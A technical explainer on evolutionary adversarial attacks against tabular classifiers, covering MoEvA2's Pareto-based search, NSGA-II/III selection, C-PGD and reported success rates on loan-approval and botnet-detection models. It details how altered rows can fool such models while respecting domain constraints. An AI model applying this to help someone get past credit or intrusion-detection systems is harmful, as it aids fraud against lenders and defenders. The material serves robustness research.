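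The developers of CoEvA2 made that comparison, and their paper gives no figures for it. The 2021 study of MoEvA2 doesn't settle the question, because its main table of success rates leaves out CoEvA2. MoEvA2 also differs in other ways, such as starting from copies of the original row instead of random values. A fair test would run the same algorithm from the same starting point on the same rows and change only how it ranks candidates. Until someone does this, the case for Pareto ranking in tabular attacks rests less on a proven gain in success rate than on convenience, since it lets a researcher attack several datasets without consulting an expert on each.

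### What a front is worth to an attacker

An attacker needs only one loan application that works, whereas an engineer designing a beam may want to see the whole range of compromises between cost and strength. When Simonetto and colleagues used MoEvA2 to produce examples for retraining their models, they too kept only one candidate per row, the one the model misclassified most confidently.

In fact, the attacker's goal contains no trade-offs, since any candidate that meets all three conditions is a success. Someone who knows t could therefore minimise a different kind of sum:

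E(x) = a·max(0, g1(x) − t) + b·max(0, g2(x) − ε) + c·g3(x)

For any positive a, b and c, E is zero for every success and positive for every failure, setting aside scores exactly equal to t. In the example, E is zero only for A. The weights would still affect how easily the search reaches zero, so they still need tuning. But the formula shows that the weighted sum favors D because it leaves out the budget, not because it adds the objectives together.

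Pareto ranking can also keep candidates that are useless to the attacker. The original row has a distance of zero and a penalty of zero, and every altered row has a distance above zero, so no candidate can ever dominate the original. A valid row with a trivial change and a slightly lower score also stays undominated unless the search finds another valid row that scores at least as low with no larger a change. A row far over the budget can remain in the first front if it has the lowest score. These rows take up places in the population and pass on their feature values. But keeping a row close to the original may help the search recover if its other candidates have become badly invalid.

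More objectives make the problem worse. If 40 candidates had independent random values on each objective, about four of them would be non-dominated with two objectives and about ten with three. In an attack the share is likely to be higher, because a lower score usually requires a larger change. Once most of the population is in the first front, dominance separates few of the candidates, so the algorithm needs another way to choose which to keep. Fonseca and Fleming (2005), in *Multiobjective Optimization and Multiple Constraint Handling with Evolutionary Algorithms*, found that only a very small part of the non-dominated set was of practical use in the problem they studied. They concluded that users should tell the algorithm which compromises they prefer.

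Researchers who turned constraints into extra objectives for ordinary optimisation problems raised similar doubts. A penalty biases the search in a particular direction. Treating the violation as a separate objective can remove that bias, but a search for valid solutions may need it. *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2003) compared the two approaches on common benchmark problems and concluded that multi-objective methods were neither efficient nor effective in practice. *Search biases in constrained evolutionary optimization* (2005) gave a milder version of the same warning. The algorithms are two decades old, and the benchmarks had only one objective before the constraints were added, whereas an attacker also wants a small change. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that more separate objectives make a better search.

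A front is more useful when the attacker doesn't know the conditions exactly. Suppose an applicant doesn't know the bank's threshold or how carefully its staff will read the form. A is closer to the truth and D has a better score, so the applicant can choose between them after the search. A researcher can also use a single run to estimate success at several budgets, provided the population covers the relevant distances. With a weighted sum, the applicant or the researcher might have to run the search again with different weights.

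### Putting one objective first

There is a middle way between adding the objectives together and treating them as equals, which is to rank them by priority. Deb proposed a rule of this kind for constrained problems with one objective. Optimisation researchers call a solution feasible if it satisfies the constraints, and his rule compares two solutions as follows:

- A feasible solution beats an infeasible one.
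- Of two feasible solutions, the one with the better objective value wins.
- Of two infeasible solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The rule never combines the objective and the violation into one score, so it needs no penalty weight. Deb tried it on a problem in which only about 0.7% of the search space was feasible. All 50 runs found a feasible solution, whereas 11 of 50 runs failed with an older method that used a penalty weight of 1. Because the rule compares infeasible solutions only by their violations, an attack that used it wouldn't need to query the model about invalid rows.

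In an attack, the objective would be the model's score. If only the domain constraints count, the rule ranks the five candidates in the same order as the weighted sum, with D first, because a weight of 1,000 makes even a small violation outweigh everything else. If the budget also counts as a constraint, D becomes infeasible and A comes first.

However, the unchanged original then comes second, ahead of B and C. This is a serious drawback for an attack that starts from a valid row. Deb's rule would always rank the original above a loan with a new term but its old instalment, so the search might never get as far as correcting the instalment. *Do We Really Need to Use Constraint Violation in Constrained Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization?* (2022) describes several attempts to soften such rules. Some researchers tolerate small violations or count how many constraints a solution breaks,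 and others use infeasible solutions to keep the population varied.

Venkatraman and Yen (2005), in *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, gave constraints even stricter priority. In its first phase, their algorithm ignores the objective and looks only for a feasible solution. This phase would have suited CoEvA2, which starts from random values, but it would achieve nothing in an attack that starts from the original row, because that row is already feasible.

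Attackers can instead give priority to fooling the model. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, did this for images while trying to change only a few pixels and keep the overall change small. They redefined dominance so that an image that fools the model always beats one that doesn't. If both images fool it, the one with the smaller Euclidean distance wins. If neither does, the one closer to fooling it wins, regardless of distance.

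Williams and Li tested this on 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with at most 1,000 queries to the model for each attack. They ran two tests, one with a defence that adds random noise and one without. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, it succeeded in 83.3% and 86.5% of cases, compared with 8.4% and 9.0% under ordinary Pareto dominance. When any wrong class would do, ordinary dominance did almost as well, with 84.3% and 87.3% compared with 85.4% and 91.5% for their rule, but it changed the images about twice as much. The ranking rule seems to have mattered more than the rest of the algorithm, because when they put it into Sparse-RS, an existing attack based on random search, that attack produced the chosen class in 83.1% and 84.4% of cases.

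These results show how badly ordinary dominance can fail, but the setting was extreme. The population had only two members, so an image with a small change and no prospect of success could take up half of it. MoEvA2 can keep many more compromises at once. The tabular models in the 2021 experiments also had only two classes, so the only wrong class was always the target, and it isn't clear which of the two image results applies better to them.

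The rule would also need to account for domain constraints. The simplest change is to count a candidate as fooling the model only if it is both valid and misclassified. The table compares how this version and the other methods would order the five loan applications.

| Method | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum (2, 1 and 1,000) | D, A, original, C, B |
| Pareto fronts | Original, A, B and D level, then C |
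| Feasible first, domain constraints only | D, A, original, C, B |
| Feasible first, budget included | A, original, C, B, D |
| Valid and misclassified first, then distance | A, D, B, C, original |

The order in the last row is close to what an attacker would want, with A first and the unchanged original last. But until the search finds a success, this rule ranks candidates only by score, so a wildly invalid loan with a score of 0.10 would rank above both B and C. CoEvA2's results without the distance objective suggest where that could lead. One remedy would be to compare unsuccessful candidates by Pareto dominance and apply the priority only to successes. Simonetto and colleagues note that their three objectives don't depend on a particular genetic algorithm, so a researcher could test this combination without redefining the attack.

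Recent work on general optimisation also prioritises the constraints themselves. *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) sorts them into those that shape the best achievable trade-offs, those that only obstruct the search and those that make no difference, and revises this classification during the search. The paper reports better results than seven recent algorithms on 63 benchmark instances and 29 real-world problems. The method was not tested on adversarial examples, but a dataset like CTU-13 would be a natural choice for such a test, because MoEvA2 currently adds the penalties for all 360 relations into one number.

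## How MoEvA2 creates and selects candidates

MoEvA2 attacks one row at a time. It keeps a population of L candidates. In each generation, it makes C children from them and keeps the best L of the parents and children combined. Simonetto and colleagues built it on R-NSGA-III, a general-purpose genetic algorithm that Vesikar, Deb and Blank published in 2018. R-NSGA-III descends from two "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithms", NSGA-II and NSGA-III, and its way of choosing survivors is easier to understand once theirs is clear.

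In outline, MoEvA2 works as follows:

```
P ← L copies of the original row x₀
repeat for the chosen number of generations:
    parents  ← random picks from P
    children ← C new rows, by two-point crossover of the parents
    mutate the children, leaving immutable features alone
    compute g1, g2 and g3 for each child
    sort P and the children together into Pareto fronts F1, F2, ...
    P ← as many whole fronts, in order, as fit into L places
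    fill any remaining places from the next front, using reference directions
return P with its values of g1, g2 and g3
```

In TabularBench, L is 203 and C is 100 by default, so 303 candidates compete for 203 places in each generation.

### Starting from copies of the original

Simonetto and colleagues fill the first population with copies of the original row because this worked better than random rows in their preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. They attribute this to the original already satisfying the constraints, which makes it easier to turn into another valid row. The perturbation budget is another reason to start from copies. If the 28 mutable loan features took random values between their bounds, the row would typically be at least 1.5 away from the original, more than seven times the budget of 0.2.

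The rows in the first population are all identical, which is a drawback because crossing two of them produces the same row again. Only mutation can change anything in the first generation.

The first round of selection also removes every child whose score has not fallen. The original dominates such a child, because the child is further from it and cannot be more valid. Nothing dominates the original, so its 203 copies are enough to fill every place. This matters for random forests, whose scores often stay exactly the same after a small change. A child with a lower score joins the copies in the first front, even if it breaks a constraint. It then has a good chance of surviving, because the reference directions favour candidates that differ from the rest.

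### Choosing parents

The paper gives two accounts of how MoEvA2 picks parents. According to the main text, it uses binary tournaments, each of which draws two candidates and keeps the one that dominates the other. In the appendix, both the text and the pseudocode describe drawing parents at random.

Choosing parents at random fits the underlying algorithm better. *Many-Objective-Optimized Semi-Automated Robotic Disassembly Sequences* (2024), which uses this family of algorithms to plan how robots and people take products apart, describes NSGA-III as picking parents at random. The U-NSGA-III variant adds a tournament, whereas R-NSGA-III keeps NSGA-III's genetic operators. The released code is a better guide for reproducing the attack than either description.

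The choice may not matter much in practice. In the first generation, all candidates are identical, so every tournament is a tie. Later, once most of the population is in the first front, one randomly drawn candidate will rarely dominate another, so the tournament usually picks one arbitrarily.

### Two-point crossover

Two-point crossover cuts both parents at the same two places and exchanges the columns between the cuts. Suppose two candidates both have an interest rate of 1% a month, and the first two columns of the table are income and loan amount:

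| Row | Income | Loan | Term | Instalment | Other debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 40,000 | 9,500 | 36 | 315.54 | 5,000 |
| Parent 2 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 36 | 332.14 | 5,000 |
| Child 1 | 43,000 | 9,500 | 36 | 315.54 | 5,000 |
| Child 2 | 43,000 | 9,500 | 36 | 332.14 | 5,000 |

Child 1 is parent 2 with the loan, term and instalment of parent 1. It combines the smaller loan with the higher income and still satisfies the instalment rule. For child 2, the cut fell between the term and the instalment, so the child has the smaller loan but the instalment of the larger one, which gives it a penalty of 16.6.

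Simonetto and colleagues say that crossover helps preserve constraint satisfaction because children keep their parents' feature values. This is true for rules about a single feature. If neither parent has a loan above the maximum, no child will. But two valid parents can still produce a child that breaks a rule relating several features, as child 2 shows.

The order of the columns therefore affects how many children are valid, which the person preparing the data may not intend. Cuts are less likely to separate neighbouring columns than distant ones, so placing the loan amount, rate, term and instalment next to each other should produce more valid children. No ordering could keep every related group together in CTU-13, which has 360 relations.

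The paper calls its operator "two-point binary crossover" but cites a 2007 paper by Deb, Sindhya and Okabe about a different operator, simulated binary crossover. Simulated binary crossover creates new values around those of the parents, so loans of 9,500 and 10,000 might produce loans of 9,450 and 10,050. The statement that children keep their parents' values is true only of two-point crossover.

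### Polynomial mutation

To introduce values that neither parent had, MoEvA2 uses polynomial mutation, which makes small changes often and large ones rarely. For a feature with value x, lower bound a and upper bound b, the basic form draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

x′ = x + δ(b − a)

where

δ = (2u)^(1/(η+1)) − 1 if u < 0.5, and

δ = 1 − (2(1 − u))^(1/(η+1)) if u ≥ 0.5.

The distribution index η controls the size of the changes. A common value is 20. For a loan of 10,000 in a table where loans range from 0 to 40,000, a draw of u = 0.3 gives δ = 0.6^(1/21) − 1, or about −0.02403. The new loan is 10,000 − 0.02403 × 40,000, or about 9,039.

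If the bounds do not interfere, a mutation moves a feature by more than a fraction d of its range with probability (1 − d)^(η+1). With η = 20, half of all mutations would therefore move the loan by less than about 1,300. Fewer than 1 in 100 would move it by more than 8,000, which would use up the whole budget of 0.2. With η = 1, half would move it by more than 29% of the range, or about 11,700.

A second setting is the probability that each feature mutates. Genetic algorithms often use 1 divided by the number of features, so that one feature changes per child on average. With 28 mutable features, this would leave about 36% of children unmutated, and in the first generation those children would be copies of the original. The loan amount and the instalment would both mutate in only about 1 child in 784.

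Changing the loan therefore usually breaks the instalment rule at first, and the row has to stay in the population until later mutations correct the instalment.

### Bounds, whole numbers and categories

The mutation operator keeps values within their bounds and does not change immutable features. Crossover preserves both properties, because all candidates have the same value in each immutable column, so swapping those values changes nothing. An implementation can also use bounds to enforce some rules about the original row. In CTU-13, for instance, the original number of connections becomes the lower bound.

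Mutating an integer as if it were continuous and rounding the result works for a column that runs from 0 to 1,000, but hardly at all for a yes/no column. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires a mutation of at least half the range, which the formula above produces about once in four million attempts when η = 20. Such columns need another operator, such as one that flips the value with a fixed probability, or a wider range to mutate in before rounding.

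Exactly one column of a one-hot category must be 1, and an operator that checks each column separately can't guarantee this. The paper's description of mutation covers only single-feature rules, so a user who wants MoEvA2 to change categories would need to include the one-hot rule among the constraints or write an operator that moves the 1 from one column to another. The second option is safer, because the first requires the search to find two matching flips. This mattered little in the loan experiments, because their budget of 0.2 ruled out any change of category.

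### Sorting into fronts

After mutation, MoEvA2 evaluates the children, which then compete with the existing population. This step comes from NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. "Elitist" refers to this competition between old and new candidates, which keeps the algorithm from losing good solutions when a generation ends.

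For each candidate, the sorting algorithm counts how many others dominate it and lists those that it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then goes through their lists and subtracts one from a candidate's count each time it appears. Those whose counts fall to zero form the second front, and so on.

In the five-loan example of the previous section, only A dominates C. A, B, D and the original start with counts of zero, and C starts with a count of one. Removing A lowers C's count to zero, which puts C in the second front.

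Deb and colleagues compare this bookkeeping with a naive method that searches for each front from scratch. With M objectives and N candidates, the naive method can require on the order of MN³ comparisons and theirs on the order of MN². For three objectives and 303 candidates, these expressions come to about 83 million and 275,000. Their method needs more memory, which grows with N² instead of N.

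The algorithm admits whole fronts, best first, until the next one is too large for the remaining places. It then chooses among the candidates in that front, none of which dominates another. NSGA-II, NSGA-III and R-NSGA-III differ mainly in how they make this choice.

### Crowding distance in NSGA-II

NSGA-II keeps the candidates with the largest crowding distance, which measures how far apart a candidate's neighbours are in their objective values. To compute it, the algorithm sorts the front by one objective at a time. The candidates at the two ends get an infinite distance, and every other candidate gets the gap between its two neighbours divided by the range of that objective. The crowding distance is the sum of these values over all objectives.

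Deb and colleagues wanted a good spread of solutions without a setting that users have to tune, as the original NSGA required. On most of their test problems, NSGA-II found a better spread than two rival algorithms and came closer to the best possible trade-offs. But a good spread is not what an attacker needs. The four loans in the first front show the problem:

| Candidate | Score, distance, penalty | Each scaled to 0–1 | Crowding distance |
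|---|---|---|---|
| Original (still rejected) | 0.72, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | infinite |
| A (succeeds) | 0.40, 0.15, 0 | 0.24, 0.50, 0 | finite |
| B (invalid) | 0.35, 0.15, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.50, 1 | infinite |
| D (over the budget) | 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | infinite |

The original has the highest score, D the largest distance and B the largest penalty, so each is at the end of some ordering. If there were room for only three loans, NSGA-II would drop A, the one that works, unless the sort happened to put A first among the three loans with a penalty of zero. NSGA-II thus protects the most invalid member of a front because that member has the largest penalty.

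### Reference directions in NSGA-III

NSGA-III replaces crowding distance with a set of reference points spread over the possible trade-offs. It first rescales the objectives. With three objectives, the points lie on a triangle where the scaled values add up to 1. The line from the origin through each point is called a reference direction. The algorithm assigns each candidate to the closest line, as *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2024) describes.

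NSGA-III then counts how many candidates it has kept for each reference point. *Energy-Aware JPEG Image Compression* (2022), which applies both NSGA-II and NSGA-III to JPEG settings, calls this the niche count and notes that a point may have no candidates. The algorithm repeatedly takes the point with the lowest count and admits the closest candidate from the front that didn't fit in full. It breaks ties at random and skips points with no candidates left to admit.

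The simplest useful set has six points, the three corners of the triangle and the midpoints of its sides. The original is closest to the corner (1, 0, 0) and D to (0, 1, 0). A is closest to the midpoint (½, ½, 0), a compromise between score and distance, and B to (0, ½, ½). Each of the four loans is closest to a different point and there is room for only three, so NSGA-III drops one at random. A survives three times out of four, much more often than under NSGA-II, but still not because it succeeds.

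Children displace copies of the original in the early generations through the same mechanism. All the copies lie on one reference line. Children with lower scores tend to lie nearer to other lines, whose counts are still zero, so the algorithm admits them before it admits more copies.

The number of points limits how finely the search can distinguish trade-offs. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) gives the number for the regular grid that Deb and Jain proposed. A triangle with p divisions per side has (p + 2)(p + 1)/2 points, so p = 2 gives the six above and p = 12 gives 91. The population should be about as large as the number of points. The example in *Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)*, a documentation page for DEAP, a Python library of evolutionary algorithms, uses 91 points and a population of 92,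 the next multiple of four.

TabularBench's default population size is 203, which doesn't match any regular grid, since p = 18 gives 190 points and p = 19 gives 210. Simonetto and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Blank, Deb and others that spaces points evenly without being limited to grid sizes. The default would fit 200 reference points plus one place for each of the three objectives, but the documentation doesn't explain the number.

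### Preferred points in R-NSGA-III

R-NSGA-III lets the user choose which trade-offs to focus on by supplying aspiration points, which are combinations of objective values the user would welcome. The algorithm concentrates its reference points around these instead of covering the whole triangle. According to the study of robotic disassembly, this suits users who have seen a first set of results and want more solutions in one region, as well as users who know from the start what they want. The survival step is otherwise the same as in NSGA-III, according to the same study.

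An attacker knows the threshold and the budget from the start. With a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.2, a natural aspiration point would be a score of 0.45, a distance of 0.15 and a penalty of zero. Reference points around it would give more places to A and similar loans, and fewer to unchanged, distant or badly invalid rows.

Yet the paper doesn't report using any such preference. It says the reference directions are meant to maximise diversity, which is the purpose of NSGA-III, and TabularBench lists no aspiration points among MoEvA2's settings. If the points are spread evenly over every trade-off, R-NSGA-III loses most of what distinguishes it from NSGA-III. Testing MoEvA2 with points placed near t and ε would be easy, since the rest of the algorithm could stay the same. However, a narrow set of points might hurt the search by removing the invalid intermediate rows it needs.

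### How the search can lose a success

Dominance alone never removes the last successful candidate from a population, because any candidate that dominates it has a score, distance and penalty at least as good and therefore also succeeds. But when the first front has more than L members, selection within that front can drop a successful loan in favor of one that is over the budget but closer to the same reference line.

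The 2021 results contain a hint that valid rows do disappear in this way. Every search started with only copies of the original row, which are valid and within the budget. For the random forest trained on loans, Simonetto and colleagues found at least one valid row within the budget for 99.98% of the 4,000 loans attacked, which means all but one. For that loan, the final population apparently contained no such row, unless a rounding error made a valid row look invalid.

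MoEvA2 returns only its last population, so a success that appeared in generation 40 and vanished in generation 60 wouldn't count. A user can avoid this by storing every success as soon as it appears. The algorithm has already computed all three objectives for each candidate, so checking for success takes almost no extra computation. TabularBench can also save the search history, but this option is off by default.

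### Picking one example

The final population can contain many successful candidates for the same row, or none. A row counts towards the success rate if at least one candidate meets all three conditions. For retraining, Simonetto and colleagues chose the successful candidate with the lowest g1, to match C-PGD, which maximises the model's error. This rule tends to pick candidates near the limit of the budget.

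Other purposes need different rules for selecting candidates. Suppose the final population contains A, with a score of 0.40 and a distance of 0.15, and a loan E, with a score of 0.47 and a distance of 0.04. The retraining rule selects A. An applicant worried about a human reviewer would prefer E, as would a researcher who wants to know how small a change can fool the model.

### What a user must choose

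Simonetto and colleagues implemented MoEvA2 with pymoo, a Python library of multi-objective algorithms that Blank and Deb (2020) present in *pymoo*. A user of TabularBench's version doesn't have to write any of the steps above but does have to supply the model and the constraints. The other main choices are:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | How long the search runs | 100 |
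| Population, L | How many candidates survive each generation | 203 |
| Children, C | How many new candidates each generation adds | 100 |
| Norm | How g2 measures distance, L2 or L∞ | none in the code, L∞ in the description |
| Distance preprocessing | Any transformation of the rows before measuring distance | a built-in function |
| Seed | The random numbers, for repeating a run | none |
| Parallel jobs | How many processes run at once | 32 |

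Simonetto and colleagues varied the number of generations across datasets, using 100 for most and 1,000 for CTU-13. Their 2021 experiments used the L2 norm, but the documentation is inconsistent about the default, so someone who leaves the norm unset could be comparing distances on a different scale from the published ones.

The documentation also describes a perturbation budget, ε, with a default of 8/255, a value common in image attacks, but the function's arguments don't include it. The search doesn't need a budget because it tries to minimize the distance. The user still has to apply ε and the threshold t when checking which returned candidates succeed. For loans, the default would be an L2 budget of about 0.03, less than a sixth of the 0.2 used in 2021.

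## Success rates against neural networks

Simonetto and colleagues first tested MoEvA2 on two neural networks, one for assessing loans and one for detecting botnet traffic. They posted the results in 2021 and published the same figures for these networks in July 2022. The search found a valid adversarial example for 97.48% of the loans and 100% of the botnet rows, while the best gradient attack in the study succeeded on 9.85% and 0%. Part of this gap exists because the gradient attacks worked poorly even when they could ignore the constraints.

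### Valid, misclassified, or both

The authors report three percentages for each attack:

- C is the share of original rows for which the attack found an altered row that satisfies the constraints and stays within the budget.
- M is the share for which it changed the prediction, whether or not the altered row is valid.
- C&M is the share for which a single altered row does both. This is the success rate.

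C and M can both be high while C&M is zero. Suppose an attack on a rejected loan application produces two altered copies. One is valid but still rejected, and the other is accepted but invalid because its instalment is wrong. The application counts towards both C and M, but not towards C&M, because neither copy is both valid and accepted.

A high C is also easy for MoEvA2 to reach, because its search starts from copies of a valid row and only has to keep one of them.

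### The two networks and the rows under attack

Both networks were small. The loan network had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons and about 5,700 weights. The botnet network had layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons and about 55,000 weights, mostly because CTU-13 has 756 input features and LCLD has 47. The botnet network predicted much better, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.72 for the loan network.

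CTU-13 has 143,000 rows for training and 55,000 for testing, but only 0.74% of them are botnet traffic. An attacker can change 432 of the features. Of the 360 relations between features, 326 are linear and 34 are not, whereas most of LCLD's ten relations are non-linear.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked all 389 botnet rows that qualified and, to limit computation, a random sample of 4,000 loans. They set MoEvA2's perturbation budget to 4 for the botnet traffic and 0.2 for the loans.

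### PGD, with and without a solver

The simplest of the three rival attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image models. It repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇l(xᵗ)))

Here l is the model's loss, which grows as the model gives the true class a lower probability. The gradient ∇l shows whether raising or lowering each mutable feature would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every mutable feature by the same step α in that direction. If the row is then further than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to distance ε.

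This update does not enforce relationships between the columns of a table. In a dataset where loans range up to 40,000 and instalments up to 1,600, the loan of 10,000 has an instalment of 332.14. If the gradient favours lowering both and α is 0.01, the first step lowers the loan by 400 to 9,600 and the instalment by 16 to 316.14. The correct instalment for a loan of 9,600 is 318.86, so this step breaks the rule.

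An obvious remedy is to repair PGD's result after it finishes. The researchers passed each altered row to a constraint solver, software that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. They asked it for a valid row close to PGD's and still within the budget. They call this attack "PGD + SAT", although the published version names the solver as Gurobi, a mathematical optimisation program.

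### C-PGD

C-PGD builds the constraints into the attack itself. It tries to maximise

l(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ω)

where y is the true class and the sum covers the domain constraints. A change that fools the model but breaks a rule therefore gains on the first term and loses on the second.

The gradient cannot handle every penalty well, so C-PGD splits the constraints into two groups. It includes a penalty in the gradient only if the penalty is convex, which means roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where the attack could get stuck. Linear rules have convex penalties. For the other rules, a repair function R corrects the affected features after each step. One iteration goes as follows:

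1. Compute the gradient of the loss and subtract the gradients of the convex penalties.
2. Move each mutable feature by α in the direction of the resulting sign.
3. Apply R to repair the remaining constraints.
4. If the row is over the budget, pull it back.

The projection, which comes last, can undo some of the repair. Suppose a column holds debts divided by income. The original applicant has debts of 5,000 and an income of 40,000, a ratio of 0.125. C-PGD raises the income to 50,000, and the repair R sets the ratio to 0.1. If the projection then pulls the row halfway back, the income becomes 45,000 and the ratio 0.1125, but the correct ratio for that income is 0.1111. When Simonetto and colleagues described C-PGD again in 2024, their formula put the repair after the projection, which avoids this problem but could push the row over the budget.

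### The results

The table gives the three measures for both networks, as percentages of the original rows.

| Dataset | Attack | C&M (success) | C (valid) | M (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 97.48 | 100 | 99.90 |
| LCLD | C-PGD | 9.85 | 61.68 | 22.03 |
| LCLD | PGD + solver | 0 | 2.43 | 0 |
| LCLD | PGD | 0 | 0 | 22.20 |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0 | 0 | 17.57 |
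| CTU-13 | PGD + solver | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Of the 4,000 loans, MoEvA2 succeeded on 3,899 and C-PGD on 394. MoEvA2 changed the model's prediction on another 97, but only with invalid applications, and failed to change it on the remaining four.

PGD alone failed because it never produced a valid row. When PGD with a solver failed, according to the paper, either the repaired row no longer fooled the model or the solver found no solution within the budget. On CTU-13, the solver always found a valid row, but the network recognised every one as botnet traffic. This is not surprising, since the solver repairs rows without any information about the model and may reverse the changes that fooled it.

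On LCLD, the solver returned a valid application for only 97 loans, even though at least one solution always exists: the original application is itself valid and within the budget. The low figure must therefore reflect the solver's difficulty with the non-linear equations or the way the researchers posed the problem.

### Why C-PGD did so badly

Simonetto and colleagues blame C-PGD's failure on CTU-13 on the number of constraints. Each of the 360 constraints adds a term to the function the attack optimizes, and the gradients of these terms point in different, sometimes opposite, directions. They note that researchers have seen similar conflicts in models that predict several labels or perform several tasks at once.

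The figures fit this explanation. Adding the penalties weakened the attack, cutting the share of misclassified botnet rows from 100% to 17.57%, but didn't make any row valid. The difference between the two datasets also fits. In CTU-13, the 326 linear relations all compete with the loss in the gradient, while in LCLD only three relations are linear and the repair function can handle many of the others.

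Even on the loans, rows that the model misclassified were less likely to be valid. Assuming that C-PGD returned one row per loan, about 45% of the misclassified rows were valid, compared with 66% of the rest. If validity and misclassification had been unrelated, C-PGD would have succeeded on about 13.6% of the loans instead of 9.85%.

But conflicting constraints can't explain why plain PGD did poorly, because plain PGD ignores them. It had the same budget as MoEvA2 and fewer constraints, so it could have reached every valid adversarial example that MoEvA2 found. A well-tuned PGD should therefore have fooled the loan network on at least 97.48% of the loans, but plain PGD fooled it on only 22.20%. Much of MoEvA2's lead on LCLD thus seems to come from a poor gradient search rather than from any inherent advantage of evolutionary search under constraints.

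In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suggested four causes for C-PGD's low success rate. It shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, doesn't react to whether the attack is making progress, doesn't check the constraints between iterations, and always starts from the original row.

The step-size schedule alone could greatly lower C-PGD's success rate. C-PGD starts with a step of ε/10 and divides it by ten each time it completes a seventh of its iterations. With 1,000 iterations and a budget of ε = 0.2, the step falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 after 284 iterations. If no feature moves by more than the step size in each iteration, the remaining 716 iterations together can shift a feature by only about 3% of its range. This would explain why extra iterations made so little difference in the original study, where C-PGD succeeded on 8.88% of the loans with 500 iterations, 9.85% with 1,000 and 10.75% with 2,000.

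C-PGD did no better on newer networks. In 2024 the group tested it on five architectures designed for tabular data, with a budget of 0.5. It didn't lower the accuracy of any of them on LCLD or CTU-13, and on a phishing dataset it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percentage points. CAPGD, the group's improved gradient attack, did far better on LCLD but also failed on CTU-13, which suggests that CTU-13's large number of constraints is itself an obstacle.

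The way the study counts successes also favours MoEvA2. MoEvA2 ends with a population of candidates and succeeds if any one of them works, whereas C-PGD ends with a single row. This is a fair measure of danger, because an attacker can use whichever candidate works. But the comparison of search methods would be fairer if C-PGD could keep every row it passes through or start from many points.

### How the budget affected success

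The 100% success rate on CTU-13 depended much more on the length of the search than on the larger budget. A budget of 4 would allow an attacker to move 16 features from their lowest value to their highest, while a budget of 0.2 isn't enough to move even one that far. But Simonetto and colleagues tried budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on CTU-13 and report similar results for all of them, both for MoEvA2 and for C-PGD. With the 100 generations that were enough for the loans, MoEvA2 succeeded on only 12.92% of the botnet rows.

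The LCLD experiments used budgets from 0.025 to 0.4. Neither MoEvA2 nor the gradient attack C-PGD gained much beyond 0.2, so a larger budget would not have made C-PGD effective. PGD's success rate was zero at every budget, with or without the solver.

For both datasets, then, the reported success rates don't depend on the exact budget, as long as it isn't very small.

### One weak model and one strong one

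The loan network has an AUROC of 0.72, so it ranks a random bad loan above a random good one only 72% of the time. The scores of the two groups must overlap a great deal, so many rejected applications probably score only slightly above the threshold and need only a small change to be approved. The 97.48% success rate therefore doesn't show that a model that clearly separates good loans from bad ones would be as easy to fool.

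However, a better loan model may not be available. The random forest trained on the same data also reached 0.72. The five architectures in the 2024 study recognised between 66% and 70% of the bad loans, and the study describes them as performing about as well as XGBoost, a leading tree-based method. Performance is probably limited by what a lender can know when someone applies. If so, a weak model is a realistic target.

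MoEvA2 fooled the CTU-13 network every time, even though the network was almost perfect on ordinary traffic. The network's high accuracy may have made the attack slower, though. In a trial run with 100 generations, its score for the botnet class fell slowly without reaching the threshold.

It is also unclear which loans were attacked. The longer version of the paper describes them as test rows that the model classified as bad, and the published version as test rows from the bad class. The difference is minor for CTU-13, because the network makes few mistakes. But the loan model is weak enough to reject many people who would have repaid. If the 4,000 included such people, some of the "successful attacks" corrected the model's mistakes.

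Chance in the selection of rows matters less. With 4,000 loans, the margin of error on 97.48% is about half a percentage point, and 389 successes out of 389 make a true rate below 99% unlikely. But these margins apply only to the two neural networks tested. MoEvA2's success rate was much lower against random forests trained on the same datasets, at 41.51% for the loans and 5.41% for the botnet traffic.

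### Later tests on other neural networks

The Luxembourg group has since run MoEvA2 on several other networks. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) compares it with C-PGD, CAPGD and CAA in nine combinations of dataset and architecture. On the three CTU-13 networks, MoEvA2 alone did as well as CAA, which uses MoEvA2 as its second stage, and no attack did better. CAA did better in the other six combinations, so MoEvA2 alone failed on some rows where a gradient attack could succeed. In the 2024 study of four datasets and five architectures, Simonetto and colleagues report that MoEvA2 had a higher success rate than CAPGD across all the datasets. These results extend the original finding to larger and more modern networks, but they come from the group that designed the attack.

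*CaFA*, by Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and eBay, provided a more independent test. They ran the official MoEvA2 code on three other datasets: phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls and personal incomes. They attacked an MLP (a plain network, here with five hidden layers of 128 neurons) and TabNet, an architecture designed for tables. They mined about 5,000 constraints for each dataset from the training data instead of writing them by hand. For the MLP, they averaged three runs, each on 1,000 different test rows.

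| Dataset | Valid, MLP | Misclassified, MLP | Both, MLP | Both, TabNet |
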